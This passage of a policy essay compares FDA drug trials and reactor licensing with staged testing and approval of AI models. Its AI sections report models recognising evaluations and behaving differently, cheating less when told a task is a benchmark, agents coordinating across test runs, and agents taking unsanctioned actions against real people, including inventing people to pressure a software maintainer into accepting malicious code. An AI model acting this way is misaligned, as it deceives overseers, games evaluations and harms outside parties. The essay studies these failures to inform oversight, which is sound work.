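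Before testing a drug in people, a company files an investigational new drug application. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigational New Drug Application* (1987), an application in effect is an exemption that lets the company ship a drug it cannot yet legally sell. The FDA has 30 days to review the application. According to NIH's *Responding to a Clinical Hold* (2024), reviewers check that the trial would not expose people to unreasonable risk and that its design suits its purpose. If the FDA does not object in time, the trial can begin. The 1938 law also let companies sell new drugs if the FDA did not object in time, but permission by default is easier to defend for a trial of a few dozen people than for a product on the market.

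The FDA can also halt a trial later, through an order called a clinical hold. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* explains that a hold on a running trial stops recruitment, and patients already taking the drug normally have to stop unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety. In phase 1, the grounds for a hold include an unreasonable risk of injury and unqualified investigators. In phases 2 and 3, the FDA can also stop a trial whose plan is "clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives". FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* reports that when the FDA was writing that rule, one commenter wanted it to cover phase 1 as well, and others wanted to drop it. The rule makes sense for large trials, because a badly designed trial puts hundreds of people at risk without answering the question.

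### Three phases

In phase 1, researchers test what dose people can tolerate and how quickly the body clears the drug. The migraine company might recruit healthy volunteers in groups of eight, with six taking the pill and two taking a placebo (a dummy pill). Each group gets a higher dose than the last. The company decides beforehand when to stop raising the dose, which might be when two people in a group have a severe reaction or when the drug level in their blood nears the level that harmed rats.

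Cancer drugs are often too toxic for healthy volunteers, so researchers test them on patients instead. In a common design, three patients get the same dose. If none has a serious toxic reaction, the next three get a higher dose. If one does, three more patients get the same dose. The increases stop once two patients at the same dose have had serious toxic reactions.

A stopping rule can't protect participants if they have all taken the drug before any harm appears. In 2006, researchers in London gave six men an antibody called TGN1412 about ten minutes apart, at one five-hundredth of a dose that monkeys had tolerated. All six went into intensive care with failing organs. Researchers now usually give a risky new drug to one person first and wait before giving it to anyone else.

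Phase 2 is the first real test of whether the drug works. Researchers might give each of 200 migraine patients a placebo or one of three doses, then compare how many days of headache each group has. The company can decide in advance to stop after 100 patients if those on the drug are doing no better than those on the placebo.

Phase 3 is meant to establish whether the benefit is real and outweighs the harm in patients like those who will use the drug. An independent committee reviews the results while the trial is running, and can recommend stopping it if the drug is hurting people, clearly works or has little chance of succeeding. The company's staff should not see these interim results. The committee needs a stricter threshold for early success than for the final analysis. If it checked five times at the usual threshold and stopped at the first good result, the chance of wrongly concluding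 that a useless drug works would rise from 2.5 per cent to about 7 per cent.

The table combines typical sizes and durations from RAPS's *Fundamentals of Pharmaceutical and Biologics Regulations* with success rates for 2014 to 2023 from Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024).

| Stage | Main question | People | Usual length | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
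| Phase 1 | What dose is tolerable? | 20–100 | Several months to 1 year | 47.3% |
| Phase 2 | Does it seem to work, and at what dose? | 100–300 | Several months to 2 years | 28.0% |
| Phase 3 | Does the benefit hold up and outweigh the harm? | 300–3,000 | 1–4 years | 55.0% |
| Application | Is the evidence good enough to approve it? | None | About 10 months for a standard review | 91.8% |

Of 1,000 drugs that enter phase 1, about 473 reach phase 2, 132 reach phase 3, 73 reach an application for approval and 67 are approved. Citeline counts a drug separately for each disease it might treat, and companies drop some drugs for business reasons. Success rates are holding steady, according to IQVIA's *Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal on AI-Enabled Programs* (2026), but development times are as long as at any point in the past decade.

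As Carpenter and Ezell explain, the FDA sees trial results on roughly the same schedule as the company. A company that gets poor results can predict the FDA's decision and decide not to apply, so the FDA's high approval rate does not mean that it would approve almost any drug.

### How a trial shows cause

The FDA approved levetiracetam, an epilepsy drug, in 1999, before researchers knew how it worked. It had failed the standard animal screens for such drugs, and the main brain protein it binds to was not identified until 2004. But randomised trials had shown that it worked. Patients who added it to their usual medicines had fewer seizures than patients who added a placebo.

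Suppose that 1,000 people with migraine take a new pill and 40 per cent of them then have half as many headaches as before. Some would have improved anyway, since people tend to join a trial when their headaches are at their worst. Researchers estimate how many by giving a placebo to a control group of similar patients. If 30 per cent of the control group improve as much, the pill accounts for only the other 10 percentage points.

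The comparison works only if the two groups are similar. If doctors chose who got the pill, they might give it to the sickest patients, or to those most likely to take it as directed. Researchers therefore use a computer to assign patients at random. On average, this balances everything that affects migraine between the groups, including causes nobody has discovered.

Blinding keeps the groups comparable after the trial starts. Patients who know they have the real pill may report fewer headaches because they expect it to work, and doctors who know may treat them differently. In a double-blind trial, neither knows. Side effects can reveal who has the real pill, and the FDA warns in its June 2026 draft guidance that this can make a trial inadequate if the result is easy to influence, such as how far a patient walks in six minutes. A trial can also be inadequate if many patients drop out. If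 those whose headaches persist leave, the pill will look better than it is.

Finally, the company has to say in advance which outcome it will measure and how it will analyse the results. Otherwise it could measure 20 outcomes and report the best. If each has a 2.5 per cent chance of wrongly favouring a useless drug, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.975^20 ≈ 0.40

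Trials can also correct a plausible theory about how a drug works. In the 1980s doctors gave encainide and flecainide to heart attack survivors with irregular heartbeats, which are a warning sign of sudden death. The drugs made the irregular beats less common, but the monitoring board of a randomised trial stopped testing them early. Of the 755 patients on the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo. In draft guidance, the FDA prefers trials that measure how patients feel, function or survive, when feasible, rather than a stand-in such as heart rhythm.

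The main difference between drug evidence and reactor evidence is that a drug company can measure an outcome without understanding every step that leads to it, whereas a reactor analyst has to trace the steps from a failed pump to a melted core. But a trial gives direct evidence only about the dose, the length of treatment and the kind of patient that the researchers studied. Applying the result to anyone else takes some knowledge of biology.

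### Luck and statistical power

Random assignment can still put more of the luckier patients in one group. Suppose the migraine trial has 500 patients on the pill and 500 on the placebo, and the true rates of improvement are 40 and 30 per cent. The standard error, which measures how far luck typically moves the difference between the groups, is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 500 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 500) = 0.03

or 3 percentage points. By the usual convention, a trial succeeds if the drug's advantage is at least 1.96 standard errors, here about 6 points. A useless drug would pass that test about 2.5 per cent of the time.

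Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If the pill's true advantage is 10 points, this trial has about a 91 per cent chance of finding an advantage above 6 points. With only 100 patients in each group, the standard error would be 6.7 points and the pill would need an observed advantage of about 13 points. Power would then fall to about 32 per cent, so the trial would probably fail even though the pill works.

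A second trial cuts the chance of a false success from 1 in 40 to about 1 in 1,600 (0.025 × 0.025), which is the 6 in 10,000 that Prasad and Makary gave. But a drug that works also has to succeed twice. If each trial has 90 per cent power, it will pass both only 81 per cent of the time.

How much the second trial matters depends on how many of the drugs entering phase 3 work. Take 1,000 drugs and trials with 90 per cent power:

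| Drugs that work | Working drugs that pass one trial | Useless drugs that pass one trial | Useless share after one trial | Useless share after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 12.5 | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 45 | 23.75 | 35% | 1.4% |

More than half of drugs in phase 3 go on to an application, so the average drug is probably closer to the first row. That supports the FDA's 2026 decision to make one trial the default. But the second row shows that a single success could easily be luck when scientists understand a disease poorly.

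The 1 in 1,600 figure also assumes that the trials do not share a flaw. The FDA therefore says that success in two different trials may be more persuasive than success in two identical ones. Its example is a diabetes drug tested in one trial on patients treated only with diet and exercise, and in another on patients who already take two or three medicines.

### What trials miss

Far fewer people take a drug before approval than after it. The main guideline on this is *Population Exposure* (1995) from ICH, the body through which American, European and Japanese regulators agree on common standards. It covers drugs, such as the migraine pill, that are meant for long-term use against conditions that are not life-threatening. Under the guideline, about 1,500 people in all should have taken the drug before approval, including 300 to 600 treated for six months and 100 for a year.

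By the rule of three, if none of the 1,500 suffers a particular harm, its true rate is below about

3 / 1,500 = 1 in 500

with 95% confidence. If a million people later took the pill, a clean record before approval would be compatible with almost 2,000 cases. A harm that strikes 1 person in 1,000 has a 22 per cent chance of not appearing among 1,500 people at all. The guideline accepts this and does not expect companies to characterise harms rarer than 1 in 1,000.

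Even when cases appear in a trial, a drug's harm can go unnoticed if it is an illness that some patients would get anyway. Suppose 1 per cent of migraine patients would have a heart attack during the trial without the pill, and the pill raises that to 1.5 per cent. With 1,500 people in each group, the expected numbers are 15 heart attacks without the pill and 22 or 23 with it, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide. Among a million users, the pill would cause 5,000 heart attacks over the same length of time.

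Delayed harms are harder still to detect, because only 100 people need to take the drug for a full year. If none of them has a serious reaction, ICH says, the company has "reasonable assurance" that the true one-year rate is no greater than 3 per cent. This figure again comes from the rule of three (3/100). US reactor law uses the same phrase but leaves it undefined. A harm that takes two years to develop might not appear at all. ICH defends its approach by saying that most side effects seem to start within a few months, though it admits that the evidence is incomplete. It asks for larger or longer studies when animal tests or similar drugs suggest a delayed harm.

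Trials also provide little evidence about unusual combinations of drugs. If 2 per cent of the 1,500 people take a certain antibiotic, only 30 have tried it with the pill. Even if all 30 are fine, the combination could still harm nearly 1 in 10. Companies sometimes exclude such patients to protect them, and the trial then provides no direct evidence about them.

Actual trials are often smaller and shorter than these examples. Most pivotal trials enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist. In 2017 Nicholas Downing and colleagues published a study that followed the 222 novel drugs the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) reports that 32 per cent of them had a new safety event over a median follow-up of 11.7 years. There were 123 events: 3 withdrawals,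 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US drug label) and 59 FDA safety communications. The median time from approval to a safety event was 4.2 years, according to *1 in 3 new drugs have safety issues after FDA approval* (Becker's Hospital Review).

Only 3 of the 222 drugs left the market for safety reasons, and a warning can make a useful drug safer, so this does not mean that the FDA was wrong to approve a third of them. Downing said the study could not show whether the FDA was finding the right number of problems. The share of drugs with problems also depends on what researchers count. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* included ordinary new warnings and found safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, by Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, used a definition like Downing's and found safety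 actions for 23 per cent of drugs approved from 2001 to 2019 (130 of 560). All three results show that regulators keep learning about a drug's harms for years, which is why they monitor drugs after approval.

### What a trial takes as given

Trial results are useful to later patients only if those patients get the same substance. If the company changes the molecule, it has a new drug. Chemists can check that a tablet made next year contains the same molecule at the same dose as the tablets in the trial.

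Later patients must also resemble the people in the trial for its results to apply to them. Most people have the same organs and handle a drug in broadly similar ways, so researchers can learn a lot about the next million patients from a trial of 1,000. The results are a weaker guide for children, pregnant women and people with failing kidneys if the trial left them out. The FDA's draft guidance therefore asks companies to recruit people like those who will use the drug, and to exclude anyone only for a scientific reason.

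The standard analysis also assumes that one person's treatment does not affect another person's result. This is reasonable for a migraine pill, because one patient's headache does not depend on whether another patient took the pill. The assumption can fail for a vaccine. If half a village is vaccinated, the other half may also catch fewer infections, which would make the vaccine look less effective than it is. Researchers can assign whole villages at random instead, but people in the same village tend to have similar results. A trial with 20 villages of 500 people therefore provides much less information than one with 10,000 unconnected patients.

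## Whether an AI model can be tested like a drug

Some AI developers already release models in stages that resemble the phases of a drug trial. They evaluate a new model in the laboratory, offer it to a limited group of users, and then release it to the public. How much anyone learns at each stage depends on who takes part and what is measured.

### Three stages of release

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to it because of a leap in its hacking ability. The laboratory stage included tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found that the model continued to improve on hacking puzzles and improved significantly on simulated attacks with many steps. For the limited release, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations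 so that they could secure their software. According to *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* (McCann, 2026), these organisations included Microsoft, Apple and Amazon's cloud business. The general release followed in June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class.

Anthropic's limited release gave defenders time to repair their software before criminals had a similar tool, a benefit that a drug trial does not have. But it was a poor test of what would happen in a general release. A phase 2 trial recruits patients with the disease that the drug is meant to treat, whereas the limited release excluded the people Anthropic was most worried about, such as ransomware gangs. Months of responsible use by Microsoft's engineers would reveal little about what such a gang might do.

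Utah is running something closer to a clinical trial. In October 2026 the state let an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor approves each of the first 100 prescriptions, reviews the next 400 after the AI has issued them, and then checks a weekly sample, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). The pilot lasts 12 months. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) exempts the company from some rules but states that this is not an endorsement or approval. The FDA's exemption for investigational drugs similarly lets a company collect evidence before anyone has decided that the product is good enough to sell.

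Utah has added three pilots to a health AI programme that Vaidya (2026) calls controversial in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*. In an earlier pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. A doctor checks the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and about 10 per cent after that, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

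Another Utah pilot, run by the company Legion, has numerical pass marks. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a doctor must agree with the AI on more than 98 per cent of the first 250 requests, which the doctor reviews before the pharmacy receives them. On the next 1,000, which doctors review afterwards, agreement must be above 99 per cent. These pass marks allow at most 4 disagreements in the first stage and 9 in the second.

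If doctors would disagree with the AI on 3 per cent of requests in the long run, it would have about a 13 per cent chance of passing the first stage by luck, but almost no chance of passing the second. Much as in drug trials, the small first stage limits how many patients a bad system can reach, and the larger second stage gives a more reliable result.

Agreement with a doctor is a convenient but limited measure. A doctor who sees the AI's suggestion first may simply accept it, and both may miss the same problem. The agreement rate also does not measure whether the patient got better.

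### How many tests are enough

The table applies the rule of three to these pilots, to a drug for long-term use, and to a large automated evaluation. It shows how high the true failure rate could still be, with 95% confidence, if a test found no failures.

| Test | Size | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| Acne pilot, first stage | 100 prescriptions | 1 in 33 |
| Acne pilot, first two stages | 500 prescriptions | 1 in 167 |
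| Legion pilot, both review stages | 1,250 requests | 1 in 417 |
| Drug before approval | 1,500 people | 1 in 500 |
| Automated AI evaluation | 30 million runs | 1 in 10 million |

The acne pilot's numbers are small, but the stakes are low because the AI can choose only from a few skin treatments. A developer that wants to support a claim of a much lower failure rate can run far more tests than a drug company, since it does not need to recruit patients. At one cent a run, 30 million runs would cost $300,000, a hundredth of the price of a cheap pivotal trial. If each run were a long task costing a dollar, they would cost $30 million, about the same as that trial, which a large AI developer could still afford.

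Someone also has to check the 30 million results, which in practice requires another program. If that program misses half of all failures, a clean result supports only the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 5 million. Testers can estimate the share it misses by planting known failures and counting how many it finds. This is harder to do for failures that nobody thought to look for.

Anthropic searched its records for cases in which its models had entered real computer systems during hacking tests. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. It missed a fourth because it had left out a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet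 access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found no further cases of similar or worse severity. Checking records on this scale is possible, but the count can be wrong if the search leaves out relevant transcripts.

Researchers can also predict some rare behaviour without running every test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues estimated how likely each question was to draw a dangerous answer from a model. The highest probability rose in a regular pattern as they added questions, and they used that pattern to forecast behaviour across up to a thousand times as many questions as they had tested. Their forecasts depend on later questions coming from the same mix as the test questions.

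That assumption is harder to satisfy than any target for the number of runs. Suppose 99.9 per cent of real requests resemble the test and never cause a failure. The other 0.1 per cent are of a kind the testers left out, and 1 in 100 of those fails. The overall failure rate is then

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001

or 1 in 100,000. That is a hundred times the rate that 30 million clean runs appeared to rule out, and running another 30 million of the same tests would not reveal it.

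### Models that recognise tests

A pill works the same way whether or not it is in a trial. Drug researchers only need to keep patients and doctors from knowing who received it, whereas AI testers also have to consider whether the model can tell it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a model it tested before release considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96 per cent of cases.

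A model may suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it would elsewhere. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests, which seem to have made the models look less safe than they were in use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was measuring made a large one. Correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the results in opposite directions.

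Other tests may make a model look safer than it is. The forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) presents tentative results from an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 could cheat on a task. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the first line of the prompt identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line reduced cheating only from 57 to 53 per cent. If a law set the limit at 10 per cent, Fable 5.2 would pass the test with that line and fail it without. The experiment used a single artificial task, so the exact figures may not apply to other tasks.

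Anthropic also looks inside its models for signs that they recognise a test. In 43 per cent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, its reviewers linked such signs to a specific choice the model made. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), however, the company offers little or no estimate of how recognising a test changed the model's behaviour. The complaint is fair, because a regulator cannot correct a test result without knowing the size and direction of the error.

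The best remedy at present is to compare test results with real use. OpenAI has begun to track the gap that Hsu and Arnesen measured, and its *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists simulated deployment among the company's methods. Outsiders can also check the tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which Transluce staff will work at OpenAI and examine how well its tests capture behaviour such as deception.

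A comparison with real use has to wait until people are using the model, so it can inform a decision on general release but not on the first limited release. It also covers only situations common enough to compare. If a model would misbehave only when given a rare opportunity, there might be no measurable gap until it got one. Observing the model in use is also becoming less reliable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

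### Users who look for failures

Patients do not usually look for the dose and diet that will make a drug poisonous, but many people look for phrasings that will get past an AI model's safeguards. If one phrasing in 10 million works, ordinary users will almost never come across it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time and post it online for others. The failure rate on ordinary requests is therefore nearly irrelevant to misuse. The developer needs to know how much effort it takes to find a phrasing that works.

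One good approach is to turn the safeguards off and measure what the model can do without them, as AISI does in its hacking tests. If the model cannot carry out an attack even then, clever phrasing should not let a user carry one out with it. Testers do not have to guess what attackers will type, but they do need the skill to draw out the model's full ability. The approach stops helping once the model can carry out the attack.

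The developer of a more capable model can pay skilled people to attack its safeguards and record how long they take to succeed. But the public can spend far more time on the problem. A hundred testers working 40 hours each put in 4,000 hours. A million users who each spend one minute trying to break the same safeguard put in nearly 17,000. Most of those users will be less skilled, but one successful method can spread to all of them. Someone may also invent a technique that turns weeks of work into minutes, which the earlier tests could not have measured.

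Developers can reduce the danger by releasing a model only to people they have vetted, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But determined attackers don't test the safeguards in large numbers until general release, when withdrawing the model affects the most people.

### Agents that influence one another

The rule of three requires independent trials, and AI agents that can reach one another may not be independent. AISI discovered this by accident in July 2026, while running a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. It had intended the runs to be separate, but according to its *Incident Report*, one agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. The agent also left instructions for reusing accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them.

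Cheating that spreads between agents can greatly reduce the value of a large sample. Suppose a developer tests 100 networks of 256 agents, or 25,600 agents in all, and sees no cheating. If the agents were independent, the result would support a cheating rate below about 1 in 8,500. But if one cheat would soon spread through a whole network, the developer has run only 100 independent trials and can conclude only that fewer than about 3 per cent of networks would start cheating. To support a rate below 1 in 10 million networks, it would have to test 30 million of them, with nearly 8 billion agents.

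AI testers can treat each network of agents as a single unit in a trial, much as vaccine researchers treat a village. They can place a cheating agent in randomly chosen networks and measure how far the cheating spreads. This works for a company that runs its own agents in a closed system. It works less well for agents that meet on the open internet, because they come from many developers and nobody can assemble the same mix beforehand. Developers could limit what agents read from one another, though that would make teams of agents less useful.

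### Harm before release

In 10 of the 122 AISI runs, agents also took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations outside the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

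Nine runs out of 43 is a high rate, but it is weak evidence about ordinary use because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off safeguards against hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the rules.

An outside partner had built the tests in the four cases that Anthropic found in its own records. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet, and it broke into other organisations' systems. One break-in happened in January 2026, and Anthropic did not discover it until August.

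A model can also do harm even if its developer never releases it, because the company can use it on its own code and research. After the July incident, AISI warned that capable agents with internal or privileged access may cause harm by acting beyond their authorised scope. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) adds that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

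Drug law partly addresses the risk of testing itself by requiring a company to get the FDA's permission before the first human trial. A regulator could require similar permission before the first risky test of an AI model, and check how the developer plans to contain it. AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after the July incident. By October it had tightened its controls on internet access, started monitoring tests as they ran, and changed how it designs them, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It then resumed most of its work.

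Testers could also copy the caution of phase 1, where one volunteer takes a risky drug before anyone else does. They could run a single agent and read its transcript before starting more. *Certified Safe* suggests estimating a model's abilities at checkpoints during training to see how predictable its progress is. This is the closest equivalent in training to raising the dose gradually, and the developer can stop if the model turns out to be much more capable than expected.

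These precautions have two main limits. First, drug developers use animal tests to choose the first human dose, and AI has no good equivalent. A smaller model is a poor substitute because developers build the larger one to do things the smaller one cannot. Second, making a test safer can make it less realistic. A sealed network protects outsiders, but it may also make the test easier for a model to recognise.

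A model's belief that it is in a simulation is not much of a safeguard. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, and they advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to believe that nothing is real. A licensing agency should follow this advice, and it should be slower to approve a model for behaving well in a test than to refuse one for behaving badly.

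### Claims that staged testing can support

Staged testing works best for claims about how a particular product affects ordinary users. These claims need tests on people, because a model's score in the laboratory can be misleading. In a 2025 study, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what was wrong and what to do about it. They randomly assigned people to use an AI model or any other source they liked. On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than the control group. The models dated from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but the method would work as well today.

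Utah could run such a trial by assigning 2,000 acne patients at random to the AI or to a doctor and comparing their skin and side effects after three months. If about 60 per cent improved in each group, the trial would measure the difference to within about 4 percentage points. That would be good evidence on whether the AI treats acne about as well as doctors do, which the present pilot's checks on prescriptions cannot show. The result would apply to similar patients and to the version of the AI tested.

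Large automated tests can support a claim that a model rarely makes accidental errors on a well-defined job, such as reading invoices, if the test cases come from real work and people keep checking a sample of the results. Tests can also support a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, if skilled testers tried hard to draw it out with the safeguards off. If a model has the ability, tests can show that its safeguards resisted certain attackers for a certain time, but not that they will stop every attacker.

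A clean record in tests is weak evidence that a model would behave well if it had a real chance to do serious damage. Nobody can safely give thousands of copies that chance and count the results, and the model may recognise a simulated chance as a test. Tests are also weak evidence of how large groups of agents from different companies would behave, because those agents will not have worked together before. In both cases, a regulator would need other evidence, such as an understanding of why the model behaves as it does or proof that the controls around it would hold. Carpenter and Ezell were hopeful in 2024 that methods for studying a model's internal workings could add to tests of its behaviour, though they left open whether those methods could produce valuable insights about large models.

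## Changes, monitoring and withdrawal after approval

The NRC and the FDA keep monitoring reactors and drugs after approving them, and they can withdraw approval. Monitoring is needed because drug trials miss rare and delayed harms, just as tests of an AI model miss much of what its users will try. To tell when a product has changed, regulators need a precise record of what they approved.

### What exactly is approved

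A reactor licence covers one plant, built to a described design on a named site. The final safety analysis report describes the equipment, the procedures and the accidents that the owner has analysed, and the owner must keep it up to date. The licence contains technical specifications, which limit how staff may run the plant. One might require staff to shut the reactor down if a backup diesel generator is out of service for more than three days.

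A drug approval covers a substance at certain doses, made by a specified process, for the uses on its label. Doctors may still legally prescribe the drug for conditions the label does not mention, which limits the FDA's control over its use.

### Changes that need fresh approval

Plant owners make small changes all the time, and the NRC would have little time for anything else if it reviewed every new valve. Under eCFR's *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments*, the owner therefore decides first whether a change needs the agency's approval. It does if it would alter the technical specifications, or if it meets any of eight criteria. These cover changes that would:

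- make an accident or malfunction in the safety report more than minimally more likely or more harmful;
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result;
- exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material;
- depart from the methods that the owner used to analyse the plant's safety.

Say an owner wants to replace the motors on the emergency pumps. If the new motors are of the same kind and just as reliable, the owner can install them and write down why they needed no approval. If the new motors have digital controls, and one software fault could stop every pump at once, the owner probably has to apply for a licence amendment. At least every 24 months, the owner must report the changes it made without approval.

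This leaves the first judgement to the company that wants the change, and the NRC may not learn of a mistake for two years. It works reasonably well because the safety report lists the accidents that the company has to check each change against.

The NRC's July 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would give owners more freedom. They could use calculated risks to show that an increase is minimal, and they could change some methods of analysis without a review if they had an acceptable programme for checking their models. Using calculated risks is reasonable for equipment with a long record. Changing methods without a review is riskier, because an error in a method can affect every result it produces.

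The FDA sorts changes to a drug by how much they could affect its quality. The table gives examples from eCFR's *§ 314.70 Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*.

| Possible effect | Example | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | A new formulation | Get approval before selling the changed drug |
| Moderate | A new type of container seal that does not affect quality | Notify the FDA 30 days before selling it |
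| Moderate, in a category the FDA has singled out | A stronger warning on the label | Notify the FDA and start at once |
| Minimal | A code stamped on the tablet | Describe it in the next annual report |

A drug company can usually strengthen a warning immediately but needs approval to weaken one. AI rules could likewise let a developer tighten a safeguard the same day but require permission to loosen it.

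### Why an AI model is hard to pin down

An AI model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are its closest equivalent to a drug's molecule. A regulator could identify an approved set of weights exactly by recording a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single number. But the same weights can behave very differently in different products. The developer adds written instructions and filters, and a customer may add tools and software that let the model work through long tasks by itself. For example, a model that answers questions about a company's invoices poses a different risk once someone connects it to the company's bank account.

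Small changes to the weights can also have wide effects. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. When asked a set of questions unrelated to code, the new version responded about 20 per cent of the time with answers such as praise for enslaving humans. The original model gave no such answers. The questions were chosen to bring out such answers, and GPT-4o is an old model. Even so, a regulator would have been badly wrong to class that fine-tuning as a minor change to a coding product.

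An AI company would struggle to apply the reactor test because it has no full list of accidents to check a change against, so it can seldom rule out a new type of accident. The number of changes reviewed would depend on how strict the regulator was, and could range from nearly all to hardly any.

A rougher system could start sooner. It would require approval for changes that weaken a model's filters or give it new powers, such as access to payments or laboratory equipment. Officials can recognise these changes without knowing how the model fails. They would find fine-tuning much harder to assess, because the change may look harmless.

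AI models also come in many versions. Carpenter and Ezell point out that after an incident with one AI system, a regulator has to work out which other systems the finding applies to. Companies that adapt a model are especially hard to observe if its developer has published the weights, because they can run it without the developer's knowledge.

### Changes agreed in advance

The FDA has a partial answer for medical devices that use AI. Under a predetermined change control plan, a company describes its future updates when it first applies, and the FDA approves the plan along with the device. The company can then make those updates without applying again. The agency reissued its guidance on these plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. According to *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a plan has three parts: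 the changes the company may make, the method for making them and testing them against preset pass marks, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

One approved example is Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis without an invasive procedure. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes an update that retrained the software. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that the software identifies) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease that it correctly clears). No patient's data could appear in both the training set and the final test. The company also compared the two versions on subgroups of patients, because an update can improve average results while making them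 worse for some patients.

Such plans are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them in 28 of the 168 AI devices that the agency authorised in 2024, and 15 of the 28 were in radiology. The plans fit radiology best because doctors can usually establish whether a scan shows a disease.

The developer of a general-purpose model could agree a similar plan, under which each update must score at least as well as the last on a fixed set of safety tests. The tests would detect an update that weakened a known safeguard, but not a new ability that they do not cover, and developers update their models largely to add abilities. The plan would therefore also need to require a full review of any update much more capable than the approved model.

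### Inspectors, event reports and near-accidents

The NRC's resident inspectors work full time at each plant and can check equipment and records directly. Teams from the regional offices visit for specialised inspections. In March 2026 the agency decided to cut routine inspection hours by an estimated 38 per cent (NRC, 2026). The resident inspectors will stay, but the regional visits will be smaller and less frequent. NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* explains that plants have performed better since 2000 and that some inspections took a lot of time and found very little.

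An inspection that finds nothing may be unnecessary, or it may be the reason staff keep the equipment in order. The NRC will find it hard to use future results to tell which is true, because it is also changing how it classifies findings and expects to record fewer minor ones. In September the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questioned whether the agency had properly evaluated the combined effect of its many reforms on safety and independent oversight.

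Owners must also report problems themselves, notifying the NRC within an hour of declaring an emergency and within four or eight hours of many less serious events. The agency publishes these notices on most working days (NRC, *Event Notification Reports for 2025*, 2025). *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) describes a further proposal that would revise the reporting of non-emergency events.

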